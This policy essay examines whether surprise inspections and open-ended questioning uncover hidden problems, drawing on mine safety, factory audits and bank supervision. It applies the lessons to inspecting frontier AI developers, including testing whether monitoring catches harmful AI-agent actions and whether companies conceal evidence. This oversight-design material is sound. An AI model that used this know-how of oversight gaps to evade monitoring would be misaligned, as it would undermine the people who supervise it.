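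An inspectorate for frontier developers could plan from its first visit to test whether surprise visits find more, instead of repeating the FDA's experiment of 2014. There are too few developers for a trial like the Danish one, but the inspectorate could draw lots before each visit to decide whether the company gets a month's notice or none. It could then compare each developer's surprise visits with its announced ones, as was done with the Indian factories, but with both kinds of visit spread over the same years. Inspectors should follow the same procedure on both kinds of visit, and a bad result should have the same consequences.

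The inspectorate could also copy the method of Barnett and colleagues. If a developer keeps logs that it can't edit, inspectors could check whether staff reviewed alarms about AI agents faster during the week of a visit than in the weeks around it. A large gap would mean that the inspectors had seen the company performing better than usual, even if nobody there had known they were coming.

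## Do surprise visits protect workers?

In a workplace inspection, the people at risk are usually the employees, who often know about the danger and could tell the inspector if they dared. Labour inspectors have for decades had the right to arrive without notice. There is good evidence that their inspections prevent injuries, but much less evidence that surprise is the reason.

### The right to arrive without notice

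The International Labour Organization's *Labour Inspection Convention, 1947 (No. 81)* lets inspectors enter any workplace under their authority "without previous notice at any hour of the day or night". They may question the employer or staff alone, copy the records that labour law requires and take samples of materials. They must tell the employer they have arrived unless doing so would hamper their work. By May 2016, 145 countries had ratified the convention, but the United States had not.

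American law does, however, punish people who warn employers. OSHA's *Advance notice of inspections*, a rule of the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration, allows notice in only four situations:

- The danger is immediate, and the employer should remove it at once.
- The inspection has to take place after business hours or needs special preparation.
- Particular people have to be present.
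- The local director decides that notice would make the inspection more thorough.

Even when advance notice is allowed, it normally can't exceed 24 hours, and the employer must promptly pass it on to the workers' representative. Anyone who gives a warning without permission faces a fine of up to $1,000, up to six months in prison, or both. Prosecutions are unlikely, though. The Justice Department has to approve every criminal case under the safety law, and it approves only a few, according to National Law Review.

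### Fewer injuries after an inspection

It is hard to measure whether inspections make workplaces safer, because inspectors often go where an accident has just happened. Injuries tend to fall after a bad year anyway, so the inspection can get credit for an improvement it didn't cause. California's inspectorate avoided this problem between 1996 and 2006 by choosing some workplaces in dangerous industries at random.

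*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces chosen at random for inspection with 409 similar ones that were not chosen. It counted injuries from insurance claims instead of the companies' own safety logs. Inspectors often make companies keep fuller logs, so recorded injuries can rise after an inspection even if actual injuries do not.

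Levine (2012) told a committee of Congress that inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs. The improvement seemed to last for at least five years, the longest period studied. Levine estimated, with many assumptions, that an inspection prevented about $230,000 in medical costs, lost production and lost earnings over those years. The researchers found no sign that inspections led to job losses or drove firms out of business.

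The inspectorate chose firms at random, but the researchers didn't have the list it drew from, so they picked the comparison firms themselves. A U.S. Department of Labor review therefore rated the evidence as moderate.

A federal programme later used a real lottery to select workplaces for inspection. Arnold Ventures, a foundation that funded research on the programme, describes a study of 13,251 of the country's more hazardous workplaces. Those selected had 3% fewer serious injuries over four years, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.07). Only about 80% of them received an inspection, and 24% of the others received one within three years, which makes the two groups more alike. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimates that each inspection in the programme prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five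 years, a 9% reduction. It also finds that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by sending its inspectors where they were likely to do the most good.

These studies compare firms that were inspected with firms that were not. California also bans advance warnings, so the inspections were generally unannounced. Announced inspections might have prevented just as many injuries, perhaps because an inspector who points out a missing machine guard is useful whether or not anyone expected the visit.

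### Upper Big Branch: a warning from the gate

On 5 April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners, the worst American coal mining disaster in 40 years. Methane caught fire at a cutting machine with worn bits and missing water sprays, and the fire ignited coal dust that the company had allowed to build up throughout the mine.

Since 1977, federal law had forbidden anyone to warn a mine of an inspection. But the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) found that the mine's owner, a subsidiary of Massey Energy, had routinely given such warnings. Inspectors arrived at the surface without notice but still had to travel underground. The head of security had told his guards to report the inspectors' arrival, and dispatchers passed the news to the crews below. According to MSHA, the dispatchers testified that managers had threatened them with consequences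 if they didn't.

After the inspectors reached the gate, the crews fixed or hid hazards, and the company changed the airflow in the areas the inspectors planned to visit. An agency can keep a visit completely secret until its inspectors arrive and still lose the surprise if the evidence is far from the entrance.

The warnings weren't the only deception:

- The company kept two sets of books. It recorded some hazards in its internal production books but left them out of the official safety book that inspectors read.
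- It had twice as many accidents in 2009 as it reported.
- Managers told miners that raising safety concerns would put their jobs at risk.

Inspectors still found many violations at the mine despite the warnings. The dust had built up over days, weeks and months, and a crew could hardly have cleaned the whole mine while an inspector travelled down. Stopping the warnings alone might not have prevented the explosion. It would have helped most with conditions that crews could change quickly, such as the airflow.

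Investigators also learned from records that the company couldn't easily rewrite. After the disaster, they downloaded data from the mine's gas detectors and found that one examiner, whose job was to check for dangerous gas, had not switched on his detector for more than two weeks before the explosion, according to MSHA. A visiting inspector would probably have seen him carrying it.

A court convicted the head of security of lying to investigators about the warnings. The mine's superintendent, Gary May, admitted to conspiring to give those warnings. Massey's chief executive, Don Blankenship, later served a year in prison for conspiring to break safety rules.

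Congress considered bills to toughen the penalty for warnings but didn't pass them, although West Virginia strengthened its own law in 2012. Inspectors did change their methods. Two weeks after the explosion, they made surprise visits to 57 mines and found that miners had received illegal warnings in at least two cases, according to International Coal News. At four mines, inspectors took over the company's phones as soon as they arrived. They also came during shifts when nobody was likely to expect them, according to Schmidt, a trade journalist. In 2012 the U.S. Department of Labor said that warnings were still too common and that the penalties seemed too weak to deter them.

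Taking over the phones would not work at an AI company, where every employee can message colleagues in seconds. A ban on announcing inspectors, like the one at American nuclear plants, may not be enough either, since managers at Upper Big Branch ordered people to break a similar ban. The gas detectors are a better model, because a log of past events is just as useful after someone at reception has warned colleagues that inspectors are there.

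### Factories that hide problems all year

Many of the factories that make clothes, toys and electronics for Western brands are in countries where government inspection is weak. After campaigns against sweatshops in the 1990s, the brands wrote codes of conduct for their suppliers and hired private firms, called social auditors, to check whether the suppliers followed them.

These audits can miss dangerous conditions. In 2012, a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan weeks after auditors had certified its working conditions. Some of the workers were trapped behind locked exits and barred windows. Judd and Kuruvilla (2020), in *Why apparel brands’ efforts to police their supply chains aren’t working*, report an average unreliability of about 45% across 40,458 factory audits.

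*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examines what makes auditors record more violations. It analyses 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, which found an average of 6.5 violations per audit. By comparing audits of the same factory, it largely separates the effect of the auditors from the quality of the factory.

| Feature of the audit | Recorded violations |
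|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent pays, instead of the brand | 8% fewer |
| Somebody on the team has audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | 6% more |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | 7% more |
| Best-trained auditor has taken seven more courses | About 15% more |
| Unannounced, compared with announced | About 3% more, possibly by chance |

The study can't show why female auditors recorded more violations, but auditors told the researchers that female workers, the majority in many factories, spoke more openly to women. The effect of payment fits the Gujarat experiment, in which auditors reported more honestly when factories no longer chose and paid them.

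Unannounced audits found only 0.2 more violations than announced ones, even though factories had several weeks to prepare for the announced ones. The *p*-value of 0.15 implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.1 fewer violations to 0.5 more, so surprise made at most a modest difference to the total. But the total counts a child worker and an unmarked aisle as one violation each, so unannounced audits could still have been better at finding the worst abuses.

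One likely reason for the small difference is that many factories keep evidence hidden all the time. Hugill, Short and Toffel (2016), in *Beyond Symbolic Responses to Private Politics*, cite reports of suppliers that keep fake records of wages and hours and coach workers on how to answer auditors. A factory that keeps false books all year has hidden the evidence before anyone decides to inspect, so the earlier comparison between notice and the time needed to hide evidence doesn't apply. Factories also sometimes refuse to let unannounced auditors in.

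Hugill and colleagues also found a possible advantage of giving notice. Suppliers had 23% fewer violations at the next audit if the previous one had been announced, and 19% fewer if it had been a surprise. Better-trained auditors seemed to help suppliers improve, but only after announced audits. The researchers argue that giving notice shows trust, and suppliers respond by cooperating and learning from the auditor.

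That is plausible, but the difference is small. The brands also decided which audits to announce, and may have given notice to suppliers that were already keen to improve. The measure counts only violations that auditors recorded, so a factory that had learned to hide more of them would appear to have improved. Still, an AI inspectorate that wants engineers to discuss a difficult safety problem openly has some reason to schedule that conversation.

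Suppliers can also move the abuse somewhere else. Plambeck and Taylor (2015), in *Supplier Evasion of a Buyer's Audit*, point out that even if a brand makes sure a supplier's own factory obeys the rules, the supplier may secretly pass some of the work to an unauthorised subcontractor. An auditor who arrives unannounced at the main factory will find no violations there, as nuclear inspectors found none at the declared buildings in Iraq. To detect the hidden workshop, the auditor could compare the size of the order with what the factory's machines and staff could have produced.

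### How more auditing can make things worse

Plambeck and Taylor show mathematically that auditing a supplier more often after discovering cheating can backfire. A supplier can pass an audit by treating its workers well or by hiding mistreatment, and more frequent audits give it more reason to do both. If hiding is easy enough, the supplier puts more effort into hiding and less into preventing harm. Publishing negative audit reports or penalising a supplier for trying to deceive an auditor can have the same effect.

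A simple example with invented numbers, much cruder than their model, shows how this happens. A factory loses 200, say in thousands of dollars, if an auditor finds a violation. Let *a* be the chance of an audit. The factory chooses *c*, the chance that it obeys the rules, and *h*, the chance that it could hide a violation from the auditor. Obeying costs 200*c*² and hiding costs 100*h*², so a little of either is cheap but perfection is expensive. The factory chooses *c* and *h* to make its total expected cost as low as possible:

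200*a*(1 − *c*)(1 − *h*) + 200*c*² + 100*h*².

The last column of the table shows what happens if hiding costs four times as much.

| Chance of an audit | Chance that the factory obeys | Chance that it could hide a violation | Chance that it obeys if hiding costs four times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10% | 23% | 12% |
| 50% | 14% | 43% | 23% |
| 75% | 13% | 65% | 33% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 43% |

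As audits become more likely, the factory at first obeys the rules slightly more, then less, because money spent on obeying them is wasted if it can hide its violations anyway. When an audit is certain, the factory spends everything on hiding. If hiding is expensive, however, more auditing does increase compliance.

Real factories won't match these numbers, but an inspectorate should make hiding difficult before it increases the number of visits. Surprise visits make hiding harder when a factory would otherwise clean up just before each audit. They do little against a second set of books. To detect that, inspectors need records the company can't edit, or employees willing to say that the other books exist.

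Plambeck and Taylor also find that a brand might do better by committing to few audits. Few audits of a frontier developer would be risky, since the example in the table doesn't include catastrophes and a regulator can do more than a brand to deter hiding.

### Talking to workers away from the factory

An interview at work is only partly private. Managers can see which workers go into the room and how long they stay, and may have chosen them. Afterwards, managers can ask them what the inspector wanted to know. A worker who fears for their job will probably repeat a coached answer even if the visit is unannounced and the questions are unscripted.

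Interviewers can avoid much of this by meeting workers at home or somewhere else they feel safe. The employer needn't know about the interview, so it can't easily tell when to coach workers or whom to punish. The Worker Rights Consortium, an American group that investigates clothing factories, relies heavily on such interviews.

They can also take place before the inspection and show the inspector where to look. If a miner at Upper Big Branch had mentioned the second set of books, inspectors could have asked for it by name, but nobody did. MSHA's free hotline for anonymous complaints received none about conditions underground at the mine in about four years. After the explosion, investigators held 310 formal interviews, and miners described the warnings, the threats and the pressure to keep hazards out of the official book.

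This shows how much the workers knew, and that an inspector shouldn't take a lack of hotline calls as a sign of safety. It is weaker evidence for routine interviews away from work, because people may talk more freely after colleagues have died, and the state had subpoenaed many of those interviewed. Direct comparisons of interviews at and away from the same workplace are rare, so nobody knows how much more interviews away from work typically reveal. Workers can also be mistaken or hold a grudge, and an interviewer away from the site can't immediately check their claims by inspecting the machine.

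People who talk to inspectors need protection, starting with secrecy. The ILO convention requires inspectors to keep the source of any complaint absolutely confidential and forbids them to hint to the employer that a complaint led to the visit. This works only if inspectors also visit places where nobody has complained, since otherwise every visit would reveal that someone had. According to Levine, about half of American workplace safety inspections respond to complaints or accidents. The other half help to hide the complaints, a benefit of random inspections that the inspection games leave out.

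Inspectors can protect workers during a visit by interviewing everyone on a shift, or a random selection, for about the same length of time each. Managers then can't tell who said something important.

The second layer is a legal ban on retaliation. American miners had one, but the president of the company that ran Upper Big Branch still threatened to "get rid of every one of you" when a foreman stopped production to fix the ventilation. A ban usually helps only after a worker has lost the job and is prepared to fight for it, perhaps for years. It is more useful if the employer expects a penalty large enough to deter such threats.

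A worker's identity is hardest to protect when only a few people know the fact they disclosed, as may often be the case in a small safety team at an AI company. If an inspector asks about a test result that only three engineers have seen, the managers have three suspects. The inspector should therefore try to find the result in a document or log before raising it with the managers.

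## What does bank supervision show about open-ended questioning?

Banking is a good place to study unscripted questioning without unannounced visits. Examiners deal with a large American bank all year, so they can rarely arrive by surprise, but they can still ask questions the bank doesn't expect. They mostly question managers, who are less likely to be too frightened to talk than the workers labour inspectors depend on, but have more time to prepare.

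### How an examination works

*Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017) describes how the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, part of the US central bank, supervised 12 of the country's largest financial firms. Researchers at the New York Fed wrote the paper, which explains the practice without evaluating how well it works. Each firm had its own team of about 12 people, plus about nine specialists in particular risks, such as bad loans or a shortage of cash.

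Most of the work is reading and talking. The team receives daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports from inside the bank, and may demand any other report or data the bank produces. Examiners pay special attention to what senior managers and directors read, because it shows what they knew when they made a decision. The head of the team meets the chief executive and the board, while other members meet the finance director, the heads of business lines and the internal auditors. Some meetings have a set agenda and others are open-ended.

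If something looks wrong, the team can investigate informally by holding extra meetings, requesting special data and testing individual transactions. A formal examination involves much the same work, but the bank gets a letter in advance and the examiners write down their questions and methods before they start. Teams often prefer informal investigations because they are faster and more flexible. In 2014, teams spent about 13% of their time on formal examinations of single firms, 11% on informal investigations and most of the rest on routine monitoring.

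The bank knows who its examiners are, but it never sees their plan for the year, so it can't tell in January which parts of its business they will investigate by December.

Most findings are confidential. Between January 2011 and November 2014, the New York Fed issued about 1,500 demands that these firms fix something, but took only about 20 formal actions of the kind the Fed usually publishes. Secrecy may make managers more candid, but it also makes it hard to tell whether supervisors are doing their job. Tarullo points out in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* that the public usually gets a glimpse of their work only after a bank has failed.

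Examiners evidently don't need to be based at a company to ask open-ended questions. The New York Fed's examiners used to have offices at the banks, and in the decade before 2014 they spent about 90% of their hours there. In 2014 the share was about 55%. Remote access to the banks' systems had improved, and the New York Fed was moving its teams back to its own building, partly to keep them independent.

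### What an open question can reveal

Eisenbach and colleagues give examples of what examiners ask in open-ended meetings, such as "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" and "What analysis did you do?" On a form, a manager would just tick "yes" to confirm that the risk committee approved the decision. Open questions bring out what evidence the committee had, who objected and what would have changed its mind. A manager who did the analysis can answer easily, but one who signed without reading has to make something up, and the examiner can check each invented detail against the committee's papers.

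Suppose a frontier developer reports on a form that staff reviewed the risks before letting an AI agent change company code overnight. An examiner asks the manager in charge how they became comfortable with this. The manager says that a monitoring system would catch any harmful change. The examiner asks how they know, and the manager cites a test from last spring. When the examiner asks which model they tested, the manager admits that it was an older, less capable one. The examiner has found a serious gap that no question on the form covered.

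Examiners also often put the same question to several people, because inconsistent answers can point to a problem. A simple example with invented numbers shows how much this can reveal. Three managers claim to have attended a safety review that never took place. They have agreed on a story, but the examiner asks each of them separately about a detail they didn't rehearse, and there are four equally plausible answers. The chance that all three give the same one is

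1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16,

so their answers will conflict about 94% of the time.

But honest people also contradict each other. If three managers attended a real review and each remembers the detail correctly 90% of the time, their answers will conflict in about 27% of cases (1 − 0.9³, assuming their mistakes never match). If one such review in ten is fictitious, a conflict raises the chance that this one is fictitious from 10% to about 28%, which is a good reason to check the records but far from proof.

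The method works best if the examiner interviews everyone before they can compare answers, and asks for each supporting document as soon as someone mentions it. A manager who takes two days to produce the minutes of a meeting may have written them during the delay.

Open questions can also catch tricks that nobody foresaw when designing the form. Tarullo gives an example from the rules on capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. International rules once required capital for promises to lend for more than a year but not for shorter ones, so banks began to make many promises that lasted just under a year. Regulators later closed this gap, and Tarullo has heard that some banks now offer "uncommitted" credit while informally assuring customers that they will honour it. Banks don't formally report such credit to regulators, so somebody inside the bank has to notice it or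 ask.

In open-ended questioning, a fluent manager may impress an examiner more than a competent one who explains things badly. Still, examiners' impressions seem to be informative. In *The Hidden Risks of Simplifying US Bank Supervision*, Seru (2026) says his own research found that supervisors' ratings of a bank's management help to predict later declines in its earnings and asset quality, including declines that balance-sheet measures often miss. This is an opinion article and gives no figures. Examiners also base those ratings on documents as well as conversations.

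Answers to open questions are also hard to compare between companies. The New York Fed partly deals with this by examining the same subject at several banks at once, and about half of its teams' work covers more than one firm. Inspectors of AI developers could similarly ask every company the same first question, such as how it decided that its newest model was safe to use internally, and then follow up freely.

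### Does closer supervision make banks safer?

In 1983 the agency that supervised savings and loan associations, or thrifts, in five southern states moved from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas. Thrifts mainly lent money to home buyers. The agency moved in a hurry and offered its staff little help relocating, so 37 of the 48 people in its supervision division resigned. Only two field supervisors stayed, and they had to watch almost 500 thrifts. The shortage lasted about two years.

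*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) compares federally chartered thrifts in these states with others that followed the same rules but still had their supervisors. The thrifts that had lost supervisors increased the share of their assets in risky property investments by about 3.5 percentage points more than the others on average, and by over seven points more by the end of 1985. They also grew much faster.

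These thrifts' reported capital even improved slightly, so they would have looked safer to anyone who read only that figure. But they had made more use of accounting items that did little to absorb losses, and without those items their capital fell by about one percentage point of assets relative to other thrifts.

Commercial banks in the same states had a different supervisor and showed no similar change, so a regional boom is an unlikely explanation. Early in 1986, other districts agreed to lend 250 supervisors and examiners for six weeks, and the additional risk-taking stopped. The newcomers had no previous knowledge of these thrifts, so inspectors can have an effect before they know a company well, at least if they arrive in large numbers. Kandrac and Schlusche roughly estimate that the shortage caused 24 extra failures, which cost the government's insurance fund $5.4 billion.

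Most bank regulators combine two jobs, examination and supervision, that the thrift system kept separate. Thrift examiners checked the accounts for technical violations and had no authority to judge what a loan was worth. Supervisors visited the thrifts, assessed their loans and managers, and pressed their boards to make changes. The move to Dallas therefore removed most of the people who could use their own judgement. But the number of examinations per thrift also fell by 28%. *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021), the published version of the study, attributes the change in risk taking to the reduction in both supervision and examination, so it can't show how much the open questions mattered.

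Closer attention also seems to help when supervision is working normally. Federal Reserve examiners spend more time on the largest banks in each of the Fed's 12 districts. A bank that is among the largest in one district may therefore get more attention than a very similar bank in a district with bigger ones. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) compared such pairs. The banks that got more attention had roughly 15–25% fewer bad loans relative to their lending, and their earnings were less volatile, but they grew about as fast and were just as profitable. The pairs may still differ in ways the researchers couldn't measure, such as how much competition they face. Hirtle and colleagues also say they can't tell which of the supervisors' actions made the difference.

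Inspectors in Portugal had unusual freedom to ask questions. When they examined the loans of the country's eight largest banking groups during its debt crisis, they could talk to loan officers and even borrowers. The timing and intrusiveness of these inspections surprised the banks. *On-Site Inspecting Zombie Lending*, by Bonfim, Cerqueiro and colleagues, studied the effect on "zombie" firms, which can't really pay their debts but survive because a bank keeps lending to them to avoid admitting its losses. After an inspection, banks were about four percentage points less likely to give a zombie firm a new loan, a fall of about a fifth.

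The 2012 inspections covered only construction, property and closely related businesses, and banks cut their zombie lending only there. If banks had changed because they feared another inspection, they should have become more careful with all their loans. Bonfim and colleagues conclude that the inspections worked because banks had to admit their losses on the loans inspectors examined, after which they had less reason to keep those borrowers in business. One tough inspection may therefore not improve a whole company. If inspectors examined only how an AI developer protects its model weights, its monitoring of AI agents might not improve at all.

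The inspections took 58 central bank employees and 289 outside auditors a total of 153,000 hours, or about 11 full-time weeks per person, and may have cost around €10 million.

All three studies suggest that skilled people with access to a bank's internal information reduce risk. None compares open questions with a fixed list, so the evidence for unscripted questioning is indirect.

### Asking about a day that has already passed

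American bank examiners used to arrive without warning and count the cash first, before anyone could borrow money to hide a shortfall. National banks also had to report their finances to their regulator, the Comptroller of the Currency. These reports at first covered fixed dates, so banks could make their finances look better beforehand. In 1869 Congress allowed the Comptroller to demand figures for a day that had already passed. Bankers still use the name "call reports", although the reports now cover a fixed date, the last day of each quarter.

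Surprise examinations probably became less common because supervisors' work changed. For many years, as Hirtle and colleagues describe, supervisors typically examined a bank once a year and judged its condition on a single date. From the early 1990s they paid more attention to how a bank managed future risks, and a bank can't fix poor risk management by borrowing cash overnight. Examiners who read a large bank's reports every day also have less need to arrive unannounced.

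But banks still react when they know the date. In October 2013 the European Central Bank announced that it would review the assets of the euro area's largest banks, based on their year-end accounts. Using detailed German records, Abbassi, Iyer, Peydró and Soto found that the banks under review then cut back on risky securities and loans. After the review, they bought risky securities again but did not return to the riskier lending. This fits the earlier comparison between the notice period and the time needed to hide evidence, because a bank can sell a bond and buy another within days, but rebuilding a set of loans takes much longer.

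The Portuguese inspectors avoided this problem in 2012. They examined loans that banks had made up to June and began work in July, so the banks could no longer change which loans were on their books.

An inspector at an AI company could do the same with the records of AI agents' permissions, by asking what the agents were allowed to do at a random moment in the past month. If the company can't edit those records, it couldn't prepare for that moment even if it knew the date of the visit a year in advance.

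### Should the test be secret?

Every year the Federal Reserve uses its own models to estimate how much the largest banks would lose in a hypothetical severe recession. This "stress test" helps determine how much capital each bank needs. For years the Fed described its models in general terms but kept important details secret. A bank that knows how the model works can buy assets whose risk the model underestimates, much as banks once made loan promises that lasted just under a year.

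Secrecy has a cost too. In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2023), Leitner and Williams show that banks facing a secret test may avoid investments that would be good for society, for fear of failing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sound loan would earn a bank 10, but that it would lose 40 if the regulator's model classed the loan as too risky. If the bank sees a 30% chance of this, the loan is worth

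10 − 0.3 × 40 = −2,

and the bank won't make it. If the regulator makes the test easier, so that the chance falls to 20%, the loan is worth 2 and the bank goes ahead. An easier test can also let some bad loans through, though. Leitner and Williams find that revealing part of the model can therefore be best, for example when a shortage of capital would not be too costly.

The Fed has been making its stress test more open. In December 2024, under pressure from large banks, it said it would invite public comments on the hypothetical recession scenarios before using them. Tarullo notes that this gives banks an early look at the test. Banking associations sued the Fed at about the same time, arguing that it was setting capital requirements through a process closed to the public. In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish its models and to seek comments before making major changes to them. It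 also published draft scenarios for the 2026 test, and issued the final ones in February 2026.

Supporters of openness have a strong case. A bad result can cost a bank billions, and a bank can't show that the model contains a mistake without seeing it. Requirements that jump from year to year without a clear explanation also make it hard to plan. But Michael Barr, a Fed governor who used to lead its supervision work, opposed the 2025 proposal, partly because banks could game a test that they know in detail. Publishing the model could also encourage all banks to buy the same assets, the ones that score well in the model, so that they would all suffer together if it were wrong.

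If a bad result leads directly to a penalty, fairness requires a good deal of openness about the test. But if it only leads the examiner to ask further questions, the company loses little from not knowing the test in advance. An AI inspectorate could publish the standard a developer has to meet, but keep secret which decisions, files and test prompts it will use to check compliance. It could publish the prompts once it has stopped using them, so outsiders could look for errors.

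### Examiners who disagree

Two examiners can look at the same bank and reach different conclusions. At many American banks with state charters, a state examiner and a federal examiner take turns on a fixed schedule. Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) used this rotation to compare the two on the same banks. Bonfim and colleagues, summarising that study in the 2020 draft of their own paper, report that federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners. Banks consequently reported worse assets and lower profits, but also more capital relative to their size.

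The differences are too large to dismiss as noise, and they can give banks a new way to game supervision. Kandrac and Schlusche report that the same study found banks under lenient supervisors put off fixing problems until stricter ones arrived. AI developers might also delay fixes if they knew which inspector was coming.

Seru, one of the researchers who found these differences, still defends examiners' judgement, arguing that examiners can disagree and yet each know something useful. That is reasonable, since two doctors may disagree about a patient and both still judge better than a questionnaire would. But a company shouldn't face restrictions just because it was assigned a stricter inspector. The Fed has other officials review its teams' proposed ratings for the largest firms, and considers those firms together to make the ratings more consistent. An AI inspectorate could also have two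 inspectors judge the same evidence separately, at least in important cases, and measure how often they disagree.

### Silicon Valley Bank: seeing a problem without acting

Good questions achieve little if nobody acts on the answers. Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank popular with technology companies, had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Most of its deposits exceeded the government insurance limit, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money when they heard about the losses. They took out $42 billion on 9 March 2023, and regulators closed the bank the next day, in what was then the second-largest bank failure in American history.

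The bank's supervisors had found problems before it failed. The Fed's own review, which Barr led, found that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. In 2020, 2021 and 2022, Fed examiners noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed interest-rate risk, but they issued no formal finding about them until November 2022. They planned to lower the bank's rating for this risk, but the bank failed first. Meanwhile, the bank had changed the assumptions in its own model to ones that made the risk look smaller.

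An unannounced visit would hardly have helped, because examiners already had much of the information they needed. They underestimated the danger and acted too slowly. Supervision isn't quick even in normal times. At the large New York firms, the less urgent demands that had been resolved by November 2014 had taken an average of 1.4 years to resolve. An AI developer might replace its most capable model several times in that time.

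Tarullo notes that Silicon Valley Bank and two other banks that failed that spring had apparently obeyed most of the detailed rules for most of the period investigators reviewed. Only the supervisors' judgement could have caught the danger in time. He suspects the problem is general. Senior officials can't easily see how well individual examiners work, so they control them through procedures, which can discourage the judgement that makes supervision useful. The weaknesses at the three banks lasted through both Republican and Democratic administrations, so a change of government alone may not fix such weaknesses.

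### Narrowing examiners' discretion

American regulators have cut back bank supervision since 2025. The Federal Reserve announced plans to reduce its supervision staff by 30%, according to a press report that Tarullo cites. According to Seru, Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, raised the threshold for formally criticising a bank and told examiners to focus less on documentation and more on core financial risks. In October 2025 two other regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, proposed limiting formal criticism mainly to practices that had caused, or were likely to cause, material financial harm.

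Defenders of the changes say that supervision had become slow and bureaucratic. Seru, a critic of the changes, concedes that examiners often apply the same old framework to very different banks, that small banks bear heavy fixed costs, and that modern data can reveal some risks earlier. Silicon Valley Bank also supports the defenders' case, since dozens of findings did not prevent a fairly simple failure. Examiners with fewer minor complaints to follow up might have pressed harder on interest rates.

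Critics can use the same bank to argue the opposite. Staff said in the Fed's review that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion. Requiring more evidence again could cause the same delay. Seru adds that weak management and a poor attitude to risk often appear before financial losses, and that many banks still had hidden losses from higher interest rates when regulators began to ease supervision.

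Both sides may be partly right, since examiners can waste time on trivial findings and also act too slowly on serious ones. Narrowing their discretion helps with the first problem but worsens the second if examiners must wait until they can prove financial harm.

Inspectors of AI developers should probably have more discretion over what they ask. Bank supervisors can learn from centuries of bank failures, but there is no agreed way to measure how dangerous an AI model is, so limiting questions to proven risks would exclude much of what inspectors need to find out. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, argues for supervision partly for this reason, since officials could build expertise before governments write rigid rules. He also acknowledges that officials could use their discretion arbitrarily or hinder useful innovation.

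However, inspectors need less discretion to impose penalties than to ask questions, because wrongly stopping a training run could cost a company a great deal of money, while a bad question wastes only a few hours. An inspectorate could let its staff ask about anything relevant to safety, but require a second opinion and published criteria before it restricts what a developer may do. To avoid repeating the delay at Silicon Valley Bank, it could also set a deadline for each serious finding, by which senior officials must either act or explain in writing why they haven't.

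## What would inspectors of an AI developer need?

Inspectors need access to the developer's computer systems, without which the freedom to ask anything is of little use. Almost everything worth checking at a frontier developer is on computers, and much of it makes sense only to people who know the company's systems. If the company needs three days to vet an inspector and set up an account, an unannounced inspection in effect gives three days' notice.

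Charnock and colleagues describe three channels through which outside evaluators could gather evidence inside a developer: its infrastructure, staff and documents. They want the developer to explain any refusal of access. They prefer evaluators who stay permanently, but an inspector on a surprise visit could use the same channels if both sides had prepared.

### Preparing before anyone picks a date

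The inspectorate could keep a pool of, say, 20 people whom every developer has already vetted, so that developers don't learn of a visit from the vetting paperwork. Each site could keep laptops and accounts ready for them. Someone from the pool could log in every few weeks to check that everything works, which would also make logins too routine to alert the developer to a real visit.

The two sides also need to agree on terms in advance. Charnock and colleagues want these to cover access, the handling of information, evaluators' independence and legal protection. For a surprise visit, the most important term may be a time limit, such as 30 minutes between arriving at reception and reading the first log. Brundage and colleagues recommend that when a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors count the missing evidence against it. The two sides could agree to treat a long delay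 the same way. No agreement can foresee every request, so somebody independent should be able to settle disputes within hours, while the company preserves the disputed files.

Developers will worry that inspectors might leak or steal secrets. Inspectors working on site may overhear conversations or see systems unrelated to the inspection. Charnock and colleagues describe how the European Central Bank handles the same problem when it inspects banks. Its inspectors work in a lockable room and have read-only access to the relevant systems. An AI developer could also screen everything that inspectors take out of the building. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) adds the option of limiting how long access lasts and how much an auditor can retrieve at once.

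Inspectors could still remember ideas and use them elsewhere. American law makes certain senior bank examiners wait a year before taking a job at a bank they supervised, and a similar rule could make AI inspectors wait before joining any developer. Charnock and colleagues argue that, with strong enough restrictions, evaluators could in some respects pose less risk than the developer's own employees, who may be free to move straight to a competitor.

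But some of these protections could undermine the inspection. If an inspector uses a laptop managed by the company, the company can see which files the inspector is reading, and so which team to warn. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers monitor evaluators' activity for security, while Brundage and colleagues want test environments in which the company can't observe or influence the tests. A developer could largely satisfy both recommendations by sending the activity log to a small security team that is barred from contacting the people under inspection until the visit ends.

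### Testing live systems

An inspector with access to live systems can see what the company's AI agents are permitted to do, whether the monitoring detects a harmful action and whether the alarm reaches a person. Testing these together is important because alarms can fail to pass from one part to the next even when each part works well on its own. METR's evaluator at Anthropic found weaknesses that would have been hard to spot without detailed knowledge of the company's infrastructure.

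Engineers can change permissions and monitoring settings in minutes, so inspectors should begin by copying the current settings and the record of recent changes. A burst of changes just after the inspectors arrived at reception would be worth investigating.

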